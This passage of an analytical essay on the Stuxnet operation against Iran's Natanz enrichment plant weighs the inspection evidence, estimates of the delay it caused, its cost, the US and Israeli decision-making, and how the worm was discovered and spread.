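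The earlier date is much better supported. The agency's report of 18 February 2010 already listed the 11 disconnected cascades. Albright and Walrond (2010) were analysing that report in *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* by 3 March, more than four months before Symantec began to investigate the malware. The sequence of versions also supports the earlier date, since only one known version that attacked rotor speed, from June 2009, existed when the losses occurred.

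The counts show no sign that Iran suffered a second loss in the summer of 2010, though one is possible. Between the May and August inspections, the number of cascades enriching fell by one, as did the number disconnected or emptied. By November, Iran was enriching with about 1,000 more centrifuges than in August. If it had lost another 1,000 in between, it would have had to replace them almost at once and carry the wreckage past the cameras. Warrick reports that analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security and Symantec thought there had been two attacks, but dated them to late 2009 and the spring of 2010.

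One later event loosely fits the informants' account, though it was a temporary halt and not the loss of 1,000 machines. In mid-November 2010, enrichment at Natanz stopped for up to a week after widespread fluctuations in how the centrifuges were running. Iran gave no reason. The institute speculated that Stuxnet was responsible, and Albright and colleagues later wondered whether Iran had stopped the plant to remove the malware.

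The informants may have remembered the events in the wrong order, since they were speaking to Sanger up to two years later. They had reason to know about the secret decisions they described, but they could not enter the plant to see the physical effects. Their figure of nearly 1,000 adds little support to the institute's estimate, which had been public since December 2010, because they could have been repeating it.

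### Estimating the delay under two baselines

To say how long an attack delayed a plant, one has to assume what the plant would have done without it. The inspectors' counts allow a rough calculation for the 299 days between the inspections of 2 November 2009 and 28 August 2010. The number of cascades enriching at the four inspections in that period was 24, 23, 24 and 23, an average of 23.5. If every cascade does the same amount of work, then:

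delay = (expected cascades − actual cascades) × days ÷ expected cascades

If the baseline is the 24 cascades that were enriching in November 2009, the delay is (24 − 23.5) × 299 ÷ 24, or about six days.

The other baseline assumes that Iran would have run all 36 cascades in A24 and A26. That was a plausible goal, since in June 2009 every cascade in A26 was either enriching or under vacuum. The delay is then (36 − 23.5) × 299 ÷ 36, or about 104 days.

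The two answers differ mainly because A26 was already in trouble by November 2009. If the malware caused that trouble, the lower baseline is misleading because it describes a plant that Stuxnet had already damaged. If something else caused it, using the higher baseline means attributing to Stuxnet a problem that Iran would have had anyway. The inspection record does not show what caused the decline, so it cannot establish which baseline is right.

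Both calculations may also exaggerate the importance of broken machines. Throughout this period Iran had at least 16 complete cascades, or 2,624 centrifuges, standing idle in A28, so a shortage of machines cannot have been the only thing holding back enrichment. Iran may have lacked trained staff, or been reluctant to start more cascades until it understood the failures in A26. In the second case, the sabotage delayed the plant more by creating doubt than by breaking centrifuges.

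Measured by uranium output, there was no delay compared with the previous quarter. Output rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when Iran disconnected 11 cascades, and then held steady. One diplomat told Warrick that the Iranians were determined to keep any fall in production out of the agency's reports. They may have kept output up partly by using more raw material. Albright and colleagues found that after February 2010 Iran fed more uranium hexafluoride into its cascades for each kilogram of product, which could mean that the centrifuges were enriching less efficiently. Output also remained far below what the IR-1 was designed to achieve.

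### Verdicts from several years to none

Sanger reports that the Obama administration internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, the security company Kaspersky Lab suggested that it might be five years or more.

The counts do not support estimates of this size for enrichment at Natanz. Even if the plant had produced nothing between November 2009 and August 2010, it would have lost only about ten months. An 18-month delay would need large effects before or after that period, but by November 2010 more centrifuges were enriching than in August 2009. The officials may have been counting something else, such as the time Iran spent searching for faults, or the larger plant it might otherwise have built. But Sanger's informants did not explain their method, and the administration was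 judging its own operation.

The Institute for Science and International Security reached a more modest conclusion in an early 2011 draft that Warrick obtained. It said Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The draft also said that Iran was thought to have only a limited supply of certain metals needed for centrifuges, so each broken machine might reduce the number it could eventually build. Albright added that the attack had damaged the Iranians' confidence.

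Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of damage was circumstantial and that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed. She relied on the agency's inventory data, which showed the plant's performance improving from year to year, including during the period of the supposed damage. She added that the attack might have benefited Iran. According to a newspaper summary quoted in Datamation's *Report Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities*, it exposed weaknesses that Iran would otherwise have missed. Barzashka thought the attack also made Iran more careful about protecting its facilities, while other governments relaxed because they believed the programme had suffered a major setback.

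Her evidence is strong against the claim that Stuxnet crippled Natanz, but weaker against the claim that it slowed the plant. She conceded that growth might have been faster without the malware, as the higher baseline assumes. Her argument that Iran benefited also depends on what Iranian engineers learned and what foreign governments believed, neither of which appears in an inventory. Iran greatly expanded its enrichment in later years, but might have done so without Stuxnet.

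None of these estimates directly measures how long Iran needed to build a nuclear weapon. In January 2011 Israel's outgoing intelligence chief said Iran could not have a bomb before 2015. Other agencies thought it could have one in less than a year if it expelled the inspectors and started a crash programme. The gap between these forecasts is larger than most estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused, and it depends largely on a political decision by Iran's leaders.

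### What the operation cost

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, estimated in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. She described these as order-of-magnitude estimates made in hindsight, so each could be wrong by a wide margin. In a policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she judged that Stuxnet had set back the nuclear programme by less than three months, which is close to the result from the higher baseline.

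Slayton thinks the attackers spent most of their money on intelligence. Breaking into a computer is fairly cheap, but sabotaging a centrifuge without being noticed requires knowledge of the physical process, which engineers often pass on by word of mouth. She thinks an attacker would probably need human spies to learn, for example, the methods and settings that Iran used to control gas pressure.

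Press reports have also given a figure of about a billion dollars, but without a public breakdown. It could cover the malware alone, or also the spying, the test centrifuges and other operations against Iran. The total depends heavily on which of these it includes. Symantec guessed that five to ten core developers worked for six months, which is at most five person-years. Even at a million dollars per person-year, that would be $5 million, a small fraction of Slayton's estimate.

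The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that the attack had a limited effect on enrichment and that only a strong state could have attempted it. This contradicts the common view that cyberweapons favour the weak because they are cheap. The modest results are also hard to blame on inexperience or a lack of money, since the attackers were reportedly among the most capable in the world.

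Researchers disagree about how far this applies to other attacks. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier and that Slayton had given no good reason for choosing it. The attackers mounted an enormous operation, he noted, while Natanz was an isolated target with rather cheap security. Slayton replied that researchers study many events because they are influential, not because they are typical. Her own theory also limits generalisation, since she argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on the particular adversaries, their skills and their goals. Her figures for Stuxnet are therefore a poor guide to what the next operation would cost.

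An expensive operation can still be worth its price. Slayton estimated that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. If a year's delay were worth that much to the attackers, three months would be worth $2.5 billion, several times what she thinks they spent. A six-day delay would be worth only about $160 million, which may be less than the operation cost. This calculation is rough, because a government may value postponing a programme differently from stopping it. Slayton notes that the United States also wanted to prevent Israel from bombing Natanz at the time. If the operation helped to do that, much of its value to Washington depended little on how many centrifuges it broke.

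## What insiders say about how the decision was made

Public knowledge of who argued for the attack and who approved it comes from officials who talked to reporters, because neither the code nor the inspectors' counts can show this. Over 18 months, David Sanger interviewed current and former American, European and Israeli officials who had taken part in the programme. They would not let him print their names, because the work was still classified. His June 2012 article, from which D'Ascanio took her extracts, is the main published account of the deliberations. Kim Zetter's published chronology differs from his in places, and the *Washington Post* separately questioned officials on the day his article appeared.

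### Bush's options in 2006

After Iran resumed enrichment, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad showed reporters around Natanz and spoke of installing 50,000 centrifuges. Russia supplied the fuel for Iran's only power reactor, so Bush's officials doubted that Natanz was for electricity. They feared that Iran would stockpile fuel that it could later enrich to weapon grade.

Sanger's informants said President Bush had no good options for responding to Iran. European governments disagreed about how much sanctions would hurt their own economies. Bush had wrongly accused Iraq of rebuilding its nuclear programme, so he had little credibility when he accused Iran. Sanger said in a Fresh Air interview, *'Obama's Secret Wars' Against America's Threats* (2012), that Bush also expected little from negotiations. Vice President Dick Cheney and other hawks urged Bush to consider bombing. The administration reviewed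 its military options several times and concluded that a strike would further inflame a region already at war, with uncertain results.

The CIA had been sabotaging Iran's programme for years. It had slipped faulty parts and designs into Iran's supply chain and rigged imported power supplies to blow up, but these efforts had little effect. The proposal Bush heard was therefore to improve an existing sabotage campaign, which was probably easier to approve than starting one.

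### The proposal and the mapping of the plant

The proposal came from General James Cartwright and a group of intelligence officials. Cartwright headed Strategic Command, which is responsible for many of America's nuclear forces, and had set up a small cyber unit there. The group told Bush and his national security team that software could get into the controllers at Natanz. The weapon would have to be far more sophisticated than any the United States had designed.

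Officials who spoke to the *Washington Post*, whose account the *Press Herald* reprinted, divided the credit differently. They said the concept was Cartwright's but Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), did "the heavy lifting". The CIA, then under Michael Hayden, contributed its authority to run covert operations and worked with the Israelis on plans for getting the malware physically into the plant.

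Nobody seems to have promised Bush much. One participant told Sanger that the aim was to "throw a little sand in the gears" and gain time. Bush was sceptical but, lacking other options, he authorised the effort.

The saboteurs first had to learn how the plant's computers controlled the centrifuges, and they used the beacon to do this. On Fresh Air, Sanger left open whether a spy, a cooperative Iranian engineer or an unwitting one had brought it into the plant. The beacon took months to send back a map of the controllers and their connections to the centrifuges. According to Sanger's article, the NSA and Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit with similar skills, began writing the worm only after that. But in the interview he said the beacon sent data to both agencies, so Israel may have joined earlier.

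### Tests on Libya's centrifuges

The two agencies then needed centrifuges to test the worm on. Libya had bought centrifuges of the same design as Iran's from A. Q. Khan, and handed them over after it gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The United States stored them at a weapons laboratory in Tennessee. The officials in charge of Olympic Games borrowed several, built copies, and divided the tests among Energy Department national laboratories. Sanger believed the controllers were at one site and the centrifuges at others.

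Officials split up the work so that even the most trusted nuclear workers could not infer what it was for. This protected the secret, but it also meant that the government's centrifuge specialists could not advise on the operation as a whole or object to it.

After several false starts, the worm worked. It waited in the test computers for days or weeks and then changed the centrifuges' speed so abruptly that they broke. Officials spread the wreckage of one centrifuge on the conference table in the White House Situation Room.

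These accounts support Langner's inference from the code that the attackers had tested their malware on real machines. They differ on the scale of the tests. Sanger's article describes small-scale tests, but on Fresh Air he spoke of a full-scale replica of the plant. Zetter testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers had built a makeshift cascade. The location of the tests is also uncertain. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* quotes an earlier *New York Times* report that Israel had spun nearly identical centrifuges at Dimona, its own nuclear site. Each government may have run its own tests, though none of the officials quoted in 2012 mentioned Dimona.

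### When Bush saw proof, and when the attacks began

Zetter gives an earlier date than Sanger for the demonstration to Bush. In *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), she writes that Bush approved the operation after seeing the results of a test in early 2006, but she does not name a source.

| Question | Sanger's article, excerpted in D'Ascanio | Press Herald | Zetter |
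|---|---|---|---|
| When did Bush authorise the operation? | After a proposal in 2006, before the mapping of the plant | No date, but officials developed the idea in 2006 | In early 2006, after a test |
| When did he see test results? | Toward the end of his term | Not stated | In early 2006 |
| When did the attack begin? | Centrifuges spun out of control in 2008 | Effects began in 2008 | An agent installed the malware in autumn 2007 |

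The disagreement about the test bears on whether Bush approved the weapon on evidence that it could work or only because he disliked the alternatives. Sanger's article suggests that Bush had no such evidence when he first approved it. On Fresh Air, however, Sanger said that the centrifuge wreckage convinced Bush to go ahead with the programme.

Bush may have given two approvals, one to develop the weapon and a later one to use it. Two stages of testing would fit that sequence. The test in early 2006 could hardly have been a rehearsal for the attack, because Iran had no complete cascade at Natanz until March of that year, and version 0.5 of the malware was written for modules of up to 18 cascades. That early test could have shown that commands from a controller can wreck a centrifuge, and the later tests could have covered the attack itself.

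Sanger writes that officials brought Bush the wreckage "toward the end" of his term, which is hard to reconcile with Bush seeing it before the first release. Someone outside the programme had a copy of version 0.5 by November 2007, when Bush still had 14 months in office. Either Sanger's date is loose, or Bush saw the wreckage after the first version was already in Iran.

The dates for the first attack are easier to reconcile, because Zetter gives the date of the installation and the officials give the date of the damage. Version 0.5 had to monitor the plant for weeks before it acted, so an infection in late 2007 could well have had its first effects in 2008.

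It is less clear what those first attacks did. The officials quoted by the Press Herald said that in 2008 centrifuges spun faster than normal until their parts warped and broke. But the only known version from that time attacked valves, and the first known version that changed rotor speed dates from June 2009. Zetter's testimony matches the code. The officials may have merged two stages of the campaign, or researchers may not have found an early speed attack. Sanger's account of the tests, in which the worm changed the centrifuges' speed while Bush was still in office, is slight evidence for an early speed attack.

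### Buying time and restraining Israel

In all these accounts, the operation was meant to delay Iran's programme, not end it. A participant quoted by the Press Herald said the idea was to "string it out as long as possible", because sudden, widespread destruction would have let the Iranians work out what had happened. Zetter told Congress that the attackers wanted time for diplomacy to bring Iran to the negotiating table. Obama told aides that if Olympic Games failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy to work.

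The other motive was to stop Israel from bombing Iran. The Americans had practical reasons to want Israel's help, since Unit 8200 had technical skills to rival the NSA's and Israel had detailed intelligence about Natanz. But several officials told Sanger that Washington also needed to persuade the Israelis that sabotage was working, and could do so only by involving them in every part of it. Zenko's *You Might Have Missed* reprints passages from Sanger's book in which American officials made the case against a strike to the Israelis. They said bombing would set the programme back a few years, after which Iran would expel the inspectors and rebuild underground with more determination. The officials also asked the CIA to review the options for a physical attack again, but none looked workable, and one participant remembered "a very short conversation".

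These two motives called for different kinds of attack, because a campaign that Iran would mistake for bad luck had to be slow, while Israel's leaders needed to see results. By the time Bush left office, according to Sanger, the attacks had caused no wholesale destruction. CISAC's *Stuxnet*, a report on Zetter's Stanford talk, adds that Iran sped up enrichment in 2008, which raised fears that it would have enough uranium for a bomb by 2010. Pressure for faster results might explain why the versions from June 2009 were cruder and spread more easily, but none of the officials gave that reason.

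The diplomatic motive also had a weakness, because Iran could harden its position if it discovered the sabotage. According to CISAC's report, Obama ordered attacks while publicly calling on Iran to negotiate. After the 2012 disclosures, a former intelligence official told the *Washington Post* that the disclosures would not make Iran eager to return to the talks. An attack meant to help diplomacy therefore had to stay secret until the diplomacy had succeeded, but this one became public while talks were still going on.

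### The handover to Obama

Sanger's 2017 book chapter *Cyber, Drones, and Secrecy* describes a private meeting between Bush and Obama at the White House shortly before the inauguration in January 2009. Bush said his successor would be foolish to abandon two programmes: drone strikes and Olympic Games. Only a very small group of aides knew about Olympic Games. Obama had heard a little about it in his security briefings as a candidate, but he did not know the details.

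Obama took the advice. He had campaigned against much of Bush's foreign policy, so his agreement suggests that support for the operation did not depend on party. It also shows how much a new president inherits with a covert programme. The attacks had already begun, an ally was deeply involved, and the president who had started them was recommending that they continue. To stop them, Obama would have had to go against all of that in his first weeks in office.

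Obama then supervised the campaign closely. Every few weeks, its designers met him in the Situation Room and unfolded a diagram of the plant so large that they called it the "horse blanket". They explained what the latest version of the worm had done and what they wanted to hit next. Sanger said on Fresh Air that Obama authorised the next step at the end of each session but did not choose individual centrifuges to target. Some of the steps were riskier than anything the planners had tried before.

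The planners had some evidence that the attacks were causing the confusion they wanted, but Obama could not tell from it how much enrichment Iran had lost. According to Sanger's informants, American intercepts showed that the Iranians were baffled. When a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage, and they dismissed staff. People at the IAEA also heard that the Iranians trusted their instruments so little that they had posted people in the plant to report by radio what they saw.

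Because Obama approved each step separately, he had many chances to stop, but he was usually judging a small extension of something he had already allowed. Sanger's informants describe him asking many questions at these meetings but mention no step that he refused. A former intelligence official told Sanger that the government had considered many more cyberattacks than it carried out, but did not say whether any of the rejected ones were aimed at Natanz.

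### Obama's worry about setting an example

One of Obama's two recurring concerns was harm to bystanders. He asked whether the worm could spread to other systems and cut the power to hospitals or towns near the plant. Sanger said Obama narrowed the programme somewhat as a result.

The other concern was the example the United States was setting. Participants told Sanger that Obama saw each attack as a move into new territory, much as earlier presidents had made with atomic weapons, intercontinental missiles and drones. No country depended more on computers than the United States, so none had more to lose if such attacks became normal. "We discussed the irony, more than once," one aide recalled. Obama decided he had no other choice if he wanted to stop Iran.

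According to Sanger's article, Obama feared that any American *acknowledgment* of using cyberweapons would help other countries, terrorists or hackers to justify their own attacks. That fear might have counted against the attack, but it became a reason to hide it, and Sanger said on Fresh Air that Obama wanted the programme to stay secret for as long as possible. But other governments can learn from an unacknowledged attack if they can work out who did it. In the 2017 chapter, Sanger writes that within seven years of the White House meeting, Russia, China, North Korea and Iran had all launched cyberattacks. That does not prove they were following an American example, since they had their own reasons to develop such weapons.

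Secrecy also left the government without a settled policy. One official told Sanger that the administration did not want a "grand theory" for a weapon whose possibilities it was still discovering. Sanger argues that the country could not debate when and under what authority to use such weapons because the government never acknowledged Olympic Games. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, whose use the country debated while keeping their design secret.

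### The meeting in the summer of 2010

In the summer of 2010 the operation's leaders learned that the worm was spreading around the world. CIA director Leon Panetta, his deputy Michael Morell, and Cartwright, by then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took the news to Obama and Vice President Joe Biden. They blamed an error in the code that had let the worm escape on an engineer's computer, but that account fits poorly with Symantec's log of the first infections.

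According to members of his national security team, Obama asked, "Should we shut this thing down?" The briefers could not tell him how much of the worm the Iranians understood, but they presented evidence that it was still disrupting Natanz. When he asked whether it could do damage elsewhere, they gave hedged answers. "I don't think we have enough information," he said, and he ordered the attacks to continue in the meantime.

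Obama could have treated the same lack of information as a reason to pause. He regarded the attacks as his best hope of disrupting the programme until sanctions hurt Iran more. A pause would have lost time immediately, while the harm from a worm loose on the internet was still hypothetical. The decision to continue was defensible on those terms, but it rested heavily on the briefers' claim that the attack was still working. If they meant that it was causing new damage, the inspectors' counts do not support them.

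Obama also had less choice than his question implied. He could hold back new versions of Stuxnet, but Langner found no command that could stop the sabotage in a controller that was already infected. Sanger does not report that anyone told Obama this.

Sanger's informants said that two more versions followed and that the last one caused the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but according to the inspection record, that loss happened months earlier. The malware does not clearly support their account either, because the latest version listed in the Symantec reports was compiled in April 2010, before the meeting. The later versions may never have left Natanz, but no independent evidence of them has appeared.

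### Who controlled the code

Officials at the 2010 meeting were also unsure which government was responsible for the worm. One briefer told Obama that the Israelis had probably modified the code, but said, "we don't know if we were part of that activity." Biden angrily blamed Israel for going too far. Sanger concluded in his article that it was unclear who introduced the error. Three days after it appeared, he told Fresh Air that the variant had been designed largely in Israel, with some American help, and that its makers had not fully tested it.

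If the briefer was telling the truth, Obama had been authorising steps in a campaign whose software his own officials could not fully account for. Washington had brought Israel into every part of the operation to restrain the Israelis, but this also gave them the means to act alone. Symantec found that separate groups probably wrote version 0.5 and the later versions, which is consistent with divided control, though two American teams could also explain it.

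Officials in both governments had reasons to slant their accounts of this part of the story. American officials could blame Israel for the mistake that exposed the operation. According to Sanger's 2017 chapter, Israeli officials privately claimed credit for the operation's success, and some said Israel had done more of the development than the United States. Zetter told Congress only that "the attackers got reckless" when they added too many ways for the second version to spread.

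### How far to trust the accounts

The basic story is credible. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who had served in Bush's Justice Department, wrote in *Sanger Attributes Stuxnet to United States and Israel* (2012) that the *New York Times* had "credibly and very publicly" attributed the attack, although its sources were anonymous. Officials gave the *Washington Post* a similar account the same day. But the two newspapers may have relied on some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.

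The details of the deliberations are less trustworthy. Neither Sanger's article nor the *Washington Post*'s account cites a memo, minutes or a written authorisation. The quotations come from memory, and the same informants appear to have misdated the largest loss of centrifuges.

The people who talked also had reputations to protect. At a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) panel with Sanger, another journalist said that officials want the public to understand that they do not make such decisions lightly, and that reporters can help them make that case. Sanger's scenes, which show a calm president asking about hospitals and worrying about setting an example, help make it. They may be accurate, but a participant who remembered a hasty or careless meeting would have had less reason to describe it. The government also had a chance to influence what Sanger published. According to a Diplomatic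 Courier review of one of his later books, he describes approaching the administration for comment and security vetting.

In remarks that the Carnegie Endowment (2012) published, Sanger called Olympic Games a clear violation of Iran's sovereignty, but he quotes few people who opposed it. Biden's reported anger was about Israel's conduct, and some officials complained that the government was not using such weapons aggressively enough against North Korea. In the book passages that Zenko reprints, the closest thing to a dissent is a general warning from a senior intelligence official, who feared that leaders would "fall in love with a whiz-bang technology" and let a tactical weapon define their strategy. None of these sources reports anyone arguing that the United States should not attack Natanz with software at all.

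### Who was in the room

According to these accounts, Cartwright and intelligence officials presented the proposal to Bush and his national security team. Intelligence officers, generals and lawyers attended Obama's regular sessions, but none of the accounts describes the lawyers' advice. The accounts name Obama, Biden, Panetta, Morell and Cartwright as present at the 2010 meeting, though others were there too. Cartwright had proposed the operation four years earlier, and Panetta and Morell led an agency that helped to run it. Obama asked whether to stop, and to advise him to do so, these three would have had to recommend ending their own programme.

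The account of that meeting includes no Israeli official, although Israel shared control of the weapon. It also includes no one from Siemens, whose controllers the worm attacked, and no one speaking for the owners of the computers it had infected. The specialists at the national laboratories were deliberately excluded.

The informants do not mention any member of Congress attending these meetings either. In the 2017 chapter, Sanger points out that cyberweapons and drones were cheap by the Pentagon's standards, so a president could experiment with them without asking Congress for a large appropriation. The informants do not say whether the congressional intelligence committees had heard about Olympic Games in some other way.

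## How the operation came to light

Seventeen months before anyone outside the operation identified the malware, the press had already reported that the United States was trying to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme through its computers. The rest came out over the next decade from security companies, officials and reporters.

### Hints in January 2009

On 11 January 2009, nine days before Obama took office, *U.S. Rejected Aid For Israeli Raid On Nuclear Site* (Sanger, 2009) reported that Bush had deflected a secret Israeli request for bunker-busting bombs for a raid on an Iranian nuclear site, and had instead told the Israelis that he had authorised new covert action against Iran's nuclear effort. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush denied Israeli plea on Iran hit* summarised the report and named Natanz as the intended target.

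The *New York Times* withheld some details of the covert action at the government's request, according to JTA's *Bush launched covert Iran ops* (2009). The newspaper reported that the Americans were trying to penetrate Iran's nuclear supply chain and undermine the electrical systems, computer systems and other networks Iran relied on. Some of these efforts were experimental. Officials therefore knew that a reporter had part of the story and bargained over how much of it he would publish.

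Sanger's book *The Inheritance*, published two days later, contained another clue. According to Zenko (2012), in *National Security Leaks and Iranian Revenge*, the book described a presidential finding from spring 2008 that covered interfering with the power supply to nuclear facilities. Sanger added that saboteurs could sometimes do this by tampering with computer code. Zenko notes that nobody published evidence confirming a cyberattack until June 2012.

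An Iranian security officer who read these reports had good reason to search the computers at Natanz, though there is no sign that anyone found anything. The publicity did not stop the attackers, who five months later compiled the first known version of Stuxnet that attacked rotor speed.

### A customer's crashing computers

The discovery of Stuxnet began when a VirusBlokAda customer in Iran reported that computers were crashing and restarting for no clear reason. Sergey Ulasen, a programmer at the company, first suspected a badly configured copy of Windows or a conflict between programs. He changed his mind when he learned that many computers on the customer's network had the same fault, including some with a fresh installation of Windows. Ulasen gave this account in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011), an interview with Eugene Kaspersky, whose Russian security company, Kaspersky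 Lab, had since hired him.

VirusBlokAda's partner in Iran, a friend of Ulasen's, phoned him on a Saturday while he was at a wedding reception. On Monday, Ulasen connected to an infected computer from Belarus and, after much effort, found the malware. He later wondered how things would have turned out if he had not known the man personally.

The Belarusian company VirusBlokAda reported its find on 17 June 2010. Ulasen had tried to warn Microsoft and Realtek, one of the two companies whose digital signatures the attackers had stolen, but neither gave him a proper answer. He then posted details on VirusBlokAda's website and on a security forum. Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime, was the first to write about them, and the head of a German testing laboratory put Ulasen in touch with the right team at Microsoft. Symantec began detecting the malware by name on 13 July. Microsoft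 published a warning three days later and a patch for the Windows shortcut flaw on 2 August.

Security companies had missed earlier chances. Symantec's timeline shows that unrelated malware had exploited the same shortcut flaw in November 2008, and that a security magazine had described another of the flaws, in the Windows printing service, in April 2009. Microsoft fixed neither flaw before Stuxnet exploited it. Symantec's software had flagged Stuxnet before July 2010, but only under the catch-all name "Trojan Horse".

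Iran's government never responded to VirusBlokAda. Ulasen's friend asked him to keep his name out of every report, and Iranian officials whom Ulasen later met in Minsk behaved as if they had never heard of the incident.

### From strange malware to a nuclear target

Frank Boldewin, a German researcher, noticed that the malware looked for Siemens industrial software. On 6 August Symantec reported that the malware could put code on an industrial controller and hide it there, which was hard to explain as spying. Kaspersky Lab said in an early statement that only a state could have backed such an attack, but that it lacked the evidence to name the attackers or the target.

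Journalists were less cautious, and the popular story that autumn was that the United States or Israel had built the worm to attack Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power station. Schneier, a security specialist, called this "almost entirely speculation". The story was wrong about the plant but, if Sanger's later informants are right, correct about who was responsible. Langner announced on 16 September, three months after the Belarusian report, that the target was Iran's nuclear programme.

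At a conference for malware researchers at the end of that month, Symantec's Liam O Murchu showed what such an attack could do. He wrote a program that inflated a balloon, then infected the program with code that kept the pump running until the balloon burst (Grooten, 2014, *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*).

That December, Albright and colleagues strengthened the case that Natanz was the target by citing both the rotor speeds in the code and the IAEA's record of disconnected centrifuge cascades.

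Symantec also measured Stuxnet's spread by monitoring the traffic that infected computers sent to the attackers' servers, starting on 20 July. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected machines in more than 155 countries, about 60 percent of them in Iran. New Iranian infections disappeared from the data on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked the connection, while Symantec kept counting infections elsewhere for another five weeks. Iran's true share was therefore probably higher.

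### Naming the two states

In January 2011 the *New York Times*, citing confidential sources, described Stuxnet as a joint American and Israeli project. The effort was still "speculated-upon but not officially confirmed", according to *CNS Expert Cited by NY Times, Others on Israel-Iran Nuclear Rivalry*, a notice from the Middlebury institute whose researcher the newspaper had quoted.

Officials in both countries then came close to confirming it. In May 2011, according to a headline by the security blogger Graham Cluley, the US Deputy Defense Secretary would not deny American authorship. That month Gary Samore, the White House coordinator for arms control, told a PBS programme that he was glad Iran was having trouble with its centrifuges, and that the United States and its allies were doing all they could to complicate matters. The *Daily Telegraph* reported that a video at the retirement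 party of Israel's military chief had listed Stuxnet among his successes. None of this was an admission, but neither government seems to have tried hard to dispel the suspicion.

Sanger's June 2012 article went much further. It gave the code name, each president's role, and an account of the meetings from people who said they attended. The Justice Department responded with a leak investigation.

Asked about the leak, Sanger replied that the code had got out through "a technological error", not through a person. *StuxNet: Covert Op-Exposing Code In, Covert Op-Exposing Code Out*, a post on the blog emptywheel, agreed that once the code was loose, nobody needed to leak anything to expose the operation. That is true of the malware and its target, which researchers had worked out by the end of 2010, but less true of authorship. Nearly two years after the discovery, as Sanger's article notes, the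 laboratories that had dissected the code had reached no conclusion about who was responsible.

Several politicians warned that the article would provoke Iran. Michael Hayden told a Senate committee that publishing the claim was "almost taunting the Iranians to respond", whether or not it was true. Zenko thought it ridiculous to suppose that Iran would decide whether to respond based on a newspaper headline. Zenko's view is more convincing, because Iran had already blamed the United States and Israel by early 2011 and probably learned far less from the article than the American public did.

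### Two accounts of how the worm got out

Sanger's informants said the worm escaped from Natanz when an engineer connected his computer to the centrifuge controls and a coding error let the worm spread to it. When he left the plant and went online, the worm did not detect that its environment had changed and began copying itself around the world. On Fresh Air, Sanger dated this mistake to the end of 2010, which cannot be right, since VirusBlokAda had found the worm by June of that year.

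Symantec had traced about 12,000 Stuxnet infections back to five organisations in Iran but refused to name them. In November 2014, to accompany the publication of Zetter's book, Kaspersky Lab identified the five in *Stuxnet: Zero victims*, using the infection logs in more than 2,000 copies of the worm. The table combines Kaspersky Lab's identifications with Symantec's dates.

| Company | Business | First infections | What followed |
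|---|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | Automation for steel and power plants | 23 June 2009; 26 April 2010 | The attackers hit the same computer both times |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | 28 June 2009; 23 March and 13 May 2010 | The March infection spread around the world |
| Neda Industrial Group | Industrial automation; under US sanctions | 7 July 2009 | No known spread beyond the company |
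| Control-Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | 7 or 19 July 2009 | No known spread beyond the company |
| "Kala", probably Kalaye Electric | Centrifuge development | 11 May 2010 | Three computers infected on one day |

Kaspersky Lab was almost certain about the first four names but had two candidates for the fifth. It thought Kalaye Electric was more likely because that company had developed and tested the IR-1.

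The global spread began with Behpajooh. On 24 April 2010 the worm passed from its network to one that probably belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, the largest steelmaker in Iran. Mobarakeh had many computers and did business with dozens of other firms, and within two or three months the worm had infected thousands of systems. By July this branch of the infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

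These records are the best evidence against the officials' account. If the worm had escaped from Natanz, at least some of the chains should begin there. Grooten reports that O Murchu concluded from the log that every infection had started outside the plant. In the Star-Advertiser's *Stuxnet software worm hit 5 industrial facilities in Iran*, O Murchu explained that Natanz probably had no direct internet connection, so an attacker might infect firms that were likely to share files with it.

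The timing also fits the supplier explanation better. The worm was moving through Iranian industry in April 2010, before the summer when the officials say they learned of its escape. But they may have learned late, so the dates alone do not refute their account.

Specialists attacked the technical side of the story as soon as it appeared. On the day of publication Peterson (2012), in *NY Times Stuxnet Article*, wrote that there was "something very wrong" with the idea of an escape through a coding error. Larry Constantine, who had helped design programming tools for Siemens controllers, went into more detail in an interview excerpted by Schneier (2012), in *Another Stuxnet Post*. He made three main points:

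- The code that Stuxnet placed on a controller could not infect an engineer's computer, because it did not include the Windows part of the worm.
- The worm could travel over local networks and on removable drives, but not across the open internet.
- It was never widespread, and VirusBlokAda found it on computers in Iran that it was already supporting.

Constantine's first point is strong if the officials meant literally that the worm jumped from a controller to a computer. But a reader of Schneier's blog objected that the computer of an engineer working on the controllers might have been infected from the plant's network. Constantine replied that in a secure plant such a computer is cut off from everything else while it is connected to a controller, but he conceded that he was not an expert in industrial security and might have some details wrong. His second point makes the account of an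 engineer going online misleading, though the engineer could still have spread the worm by joining an office network or lending someone a memory stick. His third point is partly wrong, because a worm on 100,000 computers was widespread even if it travelled between organisations that knew each other.

Stuxnet did not check where it was before copying itself, so an infected laptop outside Natanz would have spread the worm just as its developers intended. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Stuxnet "failed to recognize" its new surroundings. Kaspersky Lab cites "errors or design flaws" as the reason for the wide spread, but a design that spread the worm too effectively is different from a programming mistake.

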